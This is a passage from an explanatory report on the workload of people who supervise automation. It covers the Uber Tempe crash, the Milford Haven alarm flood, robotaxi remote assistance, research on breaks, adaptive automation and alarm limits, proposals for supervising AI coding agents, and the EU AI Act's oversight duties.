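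The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing also contributed.

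When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the person behind the wheel looked away for several seconds. Uber also limited that person to four hours per shift, reduced the maximum speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour and changed the software. Because it made these changes at about the same time, no one can tell from its later record which of them helped.

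### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and started a fire. Staff shut down several units but kept one running. About five hours after the storm, some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, traced the escape to a vessel that was filling with liquid but could not drain. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* explains that a control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open. The liquid overflowed into the flare system, which carries waste gas away to be burned, and a pipe there broke.

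HSE's full investigation, published in 1997, found that two operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is about a hundred times the rate for an intensive care nurse with two patients in the San Francisco study, and far above the limits in later alarm standards. If each alarm took ten seconds to read and judge, two people working without a pause could have dealt with 132 of them, less than half. The system also gave most alarms a high priority, so the operators couldn't rely on it to pick out the important ones.

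The displays made the fault harder to find. HSE notes that the control panel's graphics did not provide the necessary overviews of the process. The displayed valve position was wrong, so the best clue was that liquid was flowing into the vessel but not out. Operators had to compare readings from different parts of the process to see this, which would be very difficult with alarms arriving every few seconds.

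The flood of alarms can't fully explain the accident, because the operators had hours to find the fault before the last 11 minutes. An overview would have been most useful during those hours. HSE also criticised inadequate maintenance, a modification the company made without assessing its possible consequences, and the attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down. Stopping a refinery unit is expensive, so operators who were unsure what was wrong had a reason to keep it running.

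HSE recommended that companies make safety-critical alarms easy to distinguish and limit alarms to a number that an operator can monitor effectively. It called for displays that show the state of the whole process, including, where appropriate, how much material is entering and leaving. It also recommended that companies train operators to handle emergencies under stress and give them clear guidance on when to shut a plant down.

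HSE also recommended that the ultimate safety of a plant should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. Uber's design in Tempe depended on the operator even more, since she was supposed to notice the danger before any alarm sounded. An operator can fail in that role when almost nothing happens for weeks or when 25 things happen every minute, so changing the workload alone can't make the role safe.

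### What a single accident can show

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. In a nighttime police test in Tempe, an officer driving the test car could see another officer with a bicycle beside the road from 637 feet away. But the driver was moving at 5 miles per hour and was there to test how soon a pedestrian became visible. The NTSB partly corrected for this kind of hindsight by accepting that even an attentive driver might not have seen the pedestrian when the software first detected her, because drivers on a curve don't usually look outside their lane.

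Hindsight also affects how investigators judge the alarms at Milford Haven. Once they know that a valve was shut, they can pick out the alarms that pointed to it from the log. The operators had to find those alarms among all the others without knowing what they were looking for.

Accident reports also rarely count the shifts on which nothing went wrong. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, but nobody knows how often the operator was looking at a phone. One fatal crash would mean a risk of 1 in 5,000 per distracted trip if this happened on 5,000 trips, or 1 in 50 if it happened on 50. The crash is equally consistent with both figures, and a single event is a poor basis for estimating the risk in either case.

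Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators who had broken its phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But it recorded only the video checks that revealed a violation, so the 18 could be most of the operators it checked or a small fraction. There is also no count of how often operators intervened to prevent a crash. Operators told the NTSB that they routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and a record of those encounters would show how often supervision worked. The NTSB's investigation can't support its general claim that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and some laboratory participants with no other task monitored automation well.

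Pressure to find someone to blame also complicates investigations. The NTSB says that it does not assign fault, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. Yet a statement of probable cause that begins with the operator's phone can easily seem to blame her. The crash would probably not have happened as it did if she had been watching the road, and the same may be true if the factory braking had been on. Calling one of these the cause and the other a background condition is partly a choice of emphasis. Fear of blame can also make witnesses less reliable, which is why the tablet's log was so valuable.

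A good investigation brings together facts that other methods study separately. Researchers can vary the reliability of automation in a simulator, or survey workers about whether they feel tired. In Tempe, the NTSB could connect the wish to test more cars with the loss of the second operator, the fear of false alarms with the delayed braking, and the unwatched camera with a phone habit that nobody noticed. At Milford Haven, HSE could connect the valve, the displays, the alarm settings and the decision to keep the plant running. These connections show employers which combinations to look for, but not how often such combinations cause accidents.

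### Remote staff for driverless taxis

When a driverless taxi's software can't determine how to proceed, for example at an unusual road closure, it sends a request for help to a person in a remote centre. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), Waymo's remote assistance staff work in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines. Waymo (2026) reports that about 70 of them were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per person, although not all the vehicles would be on the road at once. The 70 include a team that deals with crashes and safety incidents, so fewer are available for routine requests.

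Workload also depends on how often the cars send requests for help and how long each request takes, so this ratio does not measure it. Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 per hour for each person on duty. The requests in the table are invented.

| Requests for help | Time per request | Share of each person's time |
|---|---|---|
| One for every 20 rides | 1 minute | 3% |
| One for every 2 rides | 1 minute | 28% |
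| One for every ride | 1 minute | 57% |
| One for every ride | 2 minutes | 113% |

Staff supervising 43 vehicles each could be almost idle or have more work than time, depending on how often they have to intervene. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies the office questioned refused to disclose how often remote workers intervene. The senator also asked for the companies' policies on the number of vehicles per worker. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave no ratio in its reply, and May Mobility, whose letter appeared with Aurora's, treated the information as confidential.

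One older account suggests that requests were frequent for at least some workers. A letter from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a 2021 Reuters article in which an anonymous former Waymo operator reported intervening about 30 times a day, or about once every 16 minutes in an eight-hour shift. This is one person's recollection of much earlier technology, so it can't be used to estimate the workload in 2026.

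The job also differs between companies. Waymo's ordinary remote staff give advice but don't drive, while Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. Driving one car takes a person's full attention, so a ratio of cars to workers that is manageable for giving advice could be far too high for driving. Requests also change over time within the same company. Motional says in another of the letters published with Aurora's that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026.

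Average workload doesn't show the moments when many cars need help at once. Waymo described one that followed a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Its cars could treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but some sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to congestion. This is the clearest reported case of overload in the service as a whole, but it doesn't show how much mental strain individual workers were under.

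A second incident is weaker evidence. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey describes an NTSB finding that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it incorrect information. The worker might have been overloaded, inattentive or simply mistaken, and the account doesn't say how many other requests the worker was handling. The incident shows that the software can't be relied on to reject bad advice, although the companies had said it would.

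To help prevent fatigue, Aurora gives its remote staff breaks away from their desks during 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility gives its staff a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Neither letter includes data on whether performance declines during a shift. There are no federal standards for remote assistance.

Remote staff mostly answer requests, so they don't have to watch every car continuously. This lets each person look after many cars, but it also limits what they can prevent. In the Tempe crash, the software did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact. If a similar car had called for remote help at that moment, the person answering would have had almost no time to understand the scene, however few other cars they were looking after.

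## Tests of ways to reduce the load

Researchers have tested rest breaks more rigorously than other ways of reducing the load on supervisors, in real jobs as well as laboratories, although Aurora and May Mobility gave no evidence for their own break schedules. Researchers have also run many experiments, mostly in simulators, on automation that returns work to people. The evidence for cutting alarms and for displays that explain a machine's decisions is weaker, and much of the advice on supervising AI agents is not based on trials.

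### Breaks and changes of task

European law requires airport security officers to take a ten-minute break or move to another task after 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images of baggage. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, argue that this limit has no clear empirical basis. They had officers screen simulated baggage for an hour, either with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes or with no breaks. Performance did not decline in either group, but the officers who had breaks reported less distress.

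In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) tested longer X-ray screening sessions at an international airport for four months. They randomly assigned officers to the usual 20-minute sessions or to sessions of up to 60 minutes, and analysed the 41 officers who completed at least eight sessions. Software at the airport adds images of dangerous objects to X-rays of real bags, so the researchers could count how many each officer detected. Both groups detected about 86%.

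In the longer sessions, detection fell over time only when officers inspected images quickly, which was the case for about 15% of images. In an earlier airport study that Buser and colleagues cite, officers detected 94% of the added objects at first and 87% after half an hour when they inspected more than 5.4 images a minute.

These results don't show that a compulsory hour would be safe. Officers could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the data on the last 20 minutes come mainly from people who felt able to go on. The software also showed them immediately whether they had caught an added object, and Mackworth found that such feedback reduces the decline. On average, officers put the ideal session length at 32 minutes.

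Breaks require extra staff when a post needs constant cover. An airport needs 1.5 officers for each screen if they rest for ten minutes after every 20 minutes of work, or 1.25 if they rest for ten minutes after every 40. Rotation loses less working time because officers do other useful work while away from the screen, but a change of task may not restore attention as well as rest does.

*Rest is best* (Helton and Russell, 2015) compared resting with switching tasks. In the study, 266 students watched for small ovals that appeared slightly farther from the centre of a screen than usual. After just under two minutes, some students rested for the same length of time, some watched for a particular letter instead, and some carried on with the original task. All then did the original task again. The table gives their sensitivity as *A′*, on which 1 is perfect.

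| Activity in the middle | *A′* before | *A′* after | Slowing of responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0.915 | 0.931 | 18 ms |
| Watching for a letter | 0.910 | 0.886 | 33 ms |
| Same task | 0.908 | 0.883 | 70 ms |

Switching to another monitoring task partly protected speed but did not protect sensitivity. *A′*, the measure of sensitivity, can fall merely because people become more cautious, so the figures may exaggerate the loss. The rest was also as long as the work before it, and few employers could give breaks that long. Still, the experiment suggests that an officer who leaves the X-ray screen should search bags by hand rather than watch a different screen.

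The resting students saw a countdown to the end of their break. Helton and Russell argue that people who don't know when a break will end have to keep watching for the signal to resume, so they never fully rest. An operator who spends a break listening for alarms would not fully rest either.

Breaks do not help with every task. In *Face matching in a long task*, Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues (2015) had 25 students judge whether each of 1,000 pairs of photographs showed the same person, much as a passport officer does. The students had to rest for five minutes after every 200 pairs. At the start they correctly identified about 80% of the mismatched pairs as different people, but by the end only about half. A group with no enforced breaks did about equally well. In a second experiment, moving to another room at the same intervals didn't stop the decline either.

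The students also sped up, taking 17 minutes for the first 200 pairs and less than ten for the last 200, and they increasingly answered "same person". The airport officers sped up during their sessions too. If people save effort by deciding faster, a rest may relieve their tiredness without changing the habit.

Even when a break works, the benefit can be brief. *Rostering in Air Traffic Control*, a review, recommends a break after every two hours of continuous work but cites two studies in which attention improved for only the first half hour after a break. In *Modulating break types induces divergent low band EEG processes during post-break improvement*, people reacted faster immediately after a 15-minute rest, but the improvement had disappeared by the end of the session.

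In some jobs, performance may not decline as the work goes on. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that people reading mammograms mostly performed better as they worked through a batch. They can look at a tumour on the screen for as long as they want, whereas a radar blip disappears. Breaks therefore make most sense where signals are brief and the machine sets the pace. Elsewhere, the better reason for breaks is that they make the work less distressing.

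### Automation that hands work back

If people lose track of a task because a machine does it, doing it by hand for a while should help. Parasuraman and colleagues (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display while doing two other tasks, in three 30-minute sessions. For the first 40 minutes, everyone missed most of the automation's failures. Then everyone in one group, and only the poor monitors in another, did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, both groups detected significantly more of its failures.

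The improvement is useful, but its cause is uncertain. Ten minutes of manual work may have reminded people what faults look like and how often they occur. It was also an interruption, and interruptions alone sometimes restore attention. The comparison groups had no interruption, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The experiment also doesn't show how often someone on an eight-hour shift would need to repeat the manual work, because only 40 minutes remained after it.

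Handing the task back to the operator is easy in a laboratory, but a plant manager has to find ten minutes in which the operator can safely do more. Handing it back only to operators who monitor poorly reduces the number of these periods the manager has to find, but it requires measuring how well each operator monitors, which is hard when real failures are rare.

Adaptive automation adjusts how much it helps the operator without being asked. The trigger can be a drop in the operator's performance, a sign of high workload such as a change in heart rate, or an event such as a fault. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared adaptive systems with fixed automation or manual work. With adaptive systems, workload was about 0.50 standard deviations lower, task performance 0.35 higher, and safety measures such as recovery from failures 0.30 better.

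These estimates are rough. Johnson's three confidence intervals all extend exactly 0.25 on either side of the average, which would be an odd coincidence if the results came from different sets of studies. Some studies compared adaptive automation with manual work, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation. None of the studies measured skills over the long term, although loss of practice is one of the main worries about automation.

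Johnson found the largest benefits when the system responded to the operator's state and the smallest when it responded to poor performance. People who see the machine take over after a small mistake may feel judged incapable. But the operator's state is also the hardest trigger to measure at work, because heart rate and pupil size change for many reasons besides workload.

The help must also suit the part of the job that causes the strain. Taylor, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2013), in *What to Automate*, had 60 students remotely operate a simulated ground vehicle. They had to steer it, watch its video for armed enemies and watch a map for changes. The two watching tasks were visually demanding, while the steering was easy. One group heard a sound whenever the map changed, and the other had automatic steering.

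Students with the sound performed better than those with automatic steering, but reported more time pressure and effort. When the computer helped only in the demanding periods, workload fell for the group with the sound and rose for the group with automatic steering. Automatic steering did not relieve students' visual overload, and they still had to adjust each time it switched on or off. The result fits Wickens's theory of separate resources and is a reason not to choose tasks for automation by how easy they are to automate.

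Designers have proposed adaptive systems much more often than they have tested them. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, written for the US Army, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) searched ten years of aviation research and read 133 papers in full. Only 13 used adaptive automation, and most of the others were reviews, design specifications or philosophical papers. From those 13, they drew ten recommendations, including regular periods of manual flying and a way for pilots to overrule the system. They chose the recommendations by judgement, and the 13 systems were too varied to compare directly.

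### Fewer alarms, or better-ranked ones

Removing false and useless alarms should give people more time for the remaining alarms and more reason to trust them. Hospitals have shown that they can reduce the number of alarms. At Boston Medical Center, staff on one cardiac ward changed the monitors' default limits, and audible alarms fell from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000, according to results published in 2014. A before-and-after count can't show whether nurses responded faster to the alarms that remained. Wider limits could also delay care for an occasional patient, and a study of one ward would probably be too small to detect this.

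Control rooms have numerical targets for alarm rates. The best known come from *Alarm Systems* (EEMUA 191), a guide published by EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, and now in its fourth edition (2024). Earlier editions set a benchmark of about one alarm per ten minutes in normal running and no more than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The American standard ISA-18.2 also defines one alarm per ten minutes as acceptable, and about two as the most an operator can manage over a long period.

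HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing for the oil and gas industry, describes explosions at an Australian gas plant in 1998 that killed two people and injured eight. Operators there had 300 to 400 alarms a day, near that upper limit, and routinely ignored them. In one incident they had 8,500 alarms.

| Situation | Alarms per ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Benchmark for normal running | 1 |
| Most that ISA-18.2 treats as manageable over a long period | 2 |
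| Australian gas plant, ordinary day | 2 to 3 |
| San Francisco intensive care nurse with two patients | 2.6 |
| Average in control rooms surveyed for HSE | 5 |
| EEMUA's limit just after a major upset | 10 |
| Australian gas plant, one incident | 120 |
| Milford Haven, before the explosion | 250 |

EEMUA's guide developed largely from research for HSE in the 1990s, which surveyed control rooms and their operators. The targets therefore reflect what experienced people considered manageable, not an experimental finding about when operators start to miss alarms. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* states that alarm systems should accommodate human capabilities and limitations, but that principle doesn't yield a number either. One alarm per ten minutes could be far too many if each needs half an hour of work.

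An experiment in Stanton and colleagues' *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* partly supports limiting the rate of alarms. People had to pick out important alarms from a stream in which 2%, 6% or 10% were important. The speed of the stream affected how well they detected the important alarms, but the percentage didn't. Even the slowest stream had an alarm every eight seconds, or 75 in ten minutes, so the experiment can't show whether one or two in ten minutes would be a sensible limit. Unlike the Australian operators, its participants also didn't have months to learn that most alarms were worthless.

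Stanton and colleagues reviewed published attempts to reduce alarms and found them less successful than expected. They attribute this to lost information, since an operator who no longer receives an alarm may know less about the plant. A low-level alarm that is usually useless might occasionally be the first sign of a leak. Ranking alarms avoids this loss because the minor ones stay available in a list. But ranking works only if few alarms get the top priority, and at Milford Haven most alarms got it. The usual advice is to give top priority to about 5% of alarms.

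### Showing what the machine is doing

A supervisor who can see what a machine is doing, and what it will do next, should need less effort to follow it. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are an extreme example of supervisors lacking this information. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, point out that nobody had told the pilots about the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. The pilots could not have understood the system correctly, however closely they paid attention.

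Johnson reports that people were better at judging how much to trust adaptive systems, and understood the situation better, when the systems clearly showed what they were doing. This is weaker evidence than a direct test, because designers who take care over the display may also take care over the rest of the system. Developers using ParallelPilot rated themselves much better at noticing when an agent needed attention, but not clearly better at redirecting it.

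That difference suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a display reduces work when it replaces a search and people can read it at a glance, like a light that shows whether an agent has stopped. A display that gives people more text to judge adds work. If an agent attached a 150-word explanation to each of 50 requests a day, reading them all at 238 words a minute would take about half an hour. Developers who don't have that time will skim, and a fluent but wrong explanation may then do more harm than no explanation.

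In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite studies in which people took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that it was right. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it would do. Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools are necessary but argue that explanations can be wrong and can increase misplaced trust. A safer kind of transparency would show evidence not written by the agent, such as a list of the files that actually changed.

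### Proposals for people who supervise AI agents

Most proposals for reducing the strain of supervising AI agents borrow from older research on monitoring. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks or between AI-assisted and unassisted work, and shifts that divide the supervision of long or risky jobs among several people. They also suggest having an agent finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review. Their position paper does not test any of these measures.

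The recommendation to rotate is reasonable, but the oval-watching experiment gives reason to doubt some versions of it. A reviewer who switches from checking one agent's code to checking another's is still doing much the same work. Going back to writing code by hand is a bigger change and also preserves skill, but it slows output.

Ranganathan and Ye, who observed AI users at a technology company, proposed protected pauses and holding back non-urgent notifications until a natural break. They didn't test either. Holding notifications back can reduce output. In the earlier example of five coding agents with three-minute reviews, a developer who reviews each agent's work as it finishes completes 20 jobs an hour. Reviewing all five in a row every half hour completes only ten, but gives the developer 15 uninterrupted minutes in every 30. Whether that time is worth the lost output depends on what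 the developer does with it and how many more errors they catch, which a trial would have to measure. Urgent questions would still need to get through.

A fixed limit on the number of agents has even less support. Neither BCG's survey nor the Microsoft interviews tested whether people missed more errors when assigned more tools or agents. A limit of three agents would also count three quick formatting jobs as the same load as three changes to a payment system. A cap on the share of time a person is busy makes more sense. Cummings and Guerlain suggested 70% for missile operators, but nobody has established the right figure for code review.

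Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them, and using misses as a signal for a break, rotation or retraining. Airports already do something similar by adding images of dangerous objects to X-ray scans. Staff then screen each of those bags again in case the added image hid a real threat. A software team would likewise have to make sure that no planted bug reached its customers.

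The method also needs many planted errors to estimate one person's hit rate precisely. A reviewer who catches 17 out of 20 has a hit rate of 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 97%. With so few tests, a manager could easily mistake bad luck for fatigue. The paper also warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who fear this may learn to recognize the planted errors instead of looking for real ones.

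### Duties under the EU's AI Act

Some employers will have to provide human oversight even if no one has shown how to make it work. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers systems the law classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices, but usually not ordinary coding assistants. The developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it.

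Article 26 applies to deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor how the system performs, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace.

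Neither article limits how many systems or alerts one person may supervise, or for how long. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi similarly criticize such frameworks for specifying what overseers must be able to do while barely addressing whether they realistically can. An employer could train its staff, give them a stop button and still send them more cases than they can read. The duty to provide "support" could be read to include enough time, but the Act doesn't define it that way.

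The Act, as passed in 2024, applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Employers need to check whether that change has become law, because without it the duties for the listed uses already apply.

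### When a remedy adds to the work

Hollnagel and Dekker argue that the usual remedies can make matters worse. They use "irony" to mean a solution that enlarges the problem, and they extend Bainbridge's idea from automation to training, procedures and design. In their view, all four treat people as unreliable machine parts whose behaviour needs to vary less. But designers can't foresee every situation, and systems work because people adjust to what the designers missed. A procedure that prevents such adjustments can leave workers helpless when they need to improvise.

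In one of their examples, a new monitoring system was supposed to help anaesthetic teams follow patients during heart surgery. To see rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to reconfigure the display by hand before every operation, and they did this so routinely that they called the result the "normal" screen. The system had added to their work, and their clever workaround hid the fault in its design.

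The risk in this argument is real, and it applies to several of the remedies above. Adaptive automation gives workers another machine whose behaviour they have to anticipate. Explanations give them more text to check, and approval requests add a procedure that many developers now follow by reflex. Hollnagel and Dekker's practical advice is easy to follow. They suggest asking workers what obstacles the organisation puts in their way, and what the stupidest thing is that it asks them to do to make a system work.

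However, the argument goes too far as a general claim about training, procedures and automation. Hollnagel and Dekker offer examples and reasoning, but they present no new data and don't compare workplaces with and without a remedy. Their account of the 737 MAX counts against the general claim, since they blame the crashes partly on the decision to give pilots no extra training. Variation is also not always useful. At the airport, differences between officers explained far more of the variation in detection than time on task and pace did, and lower detection by some officers doesn't benefit passengers.

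Their argument is most useful as a reason to measure the work that a remedy creates. An employer could time how long people spend reading an agent's explanations and how much checking time the explanations save. If reading an explanation takes 38 seconds and saves 20 seconds of checking, it adds to the load and is worth keeping only if it also helps people catch more errors.
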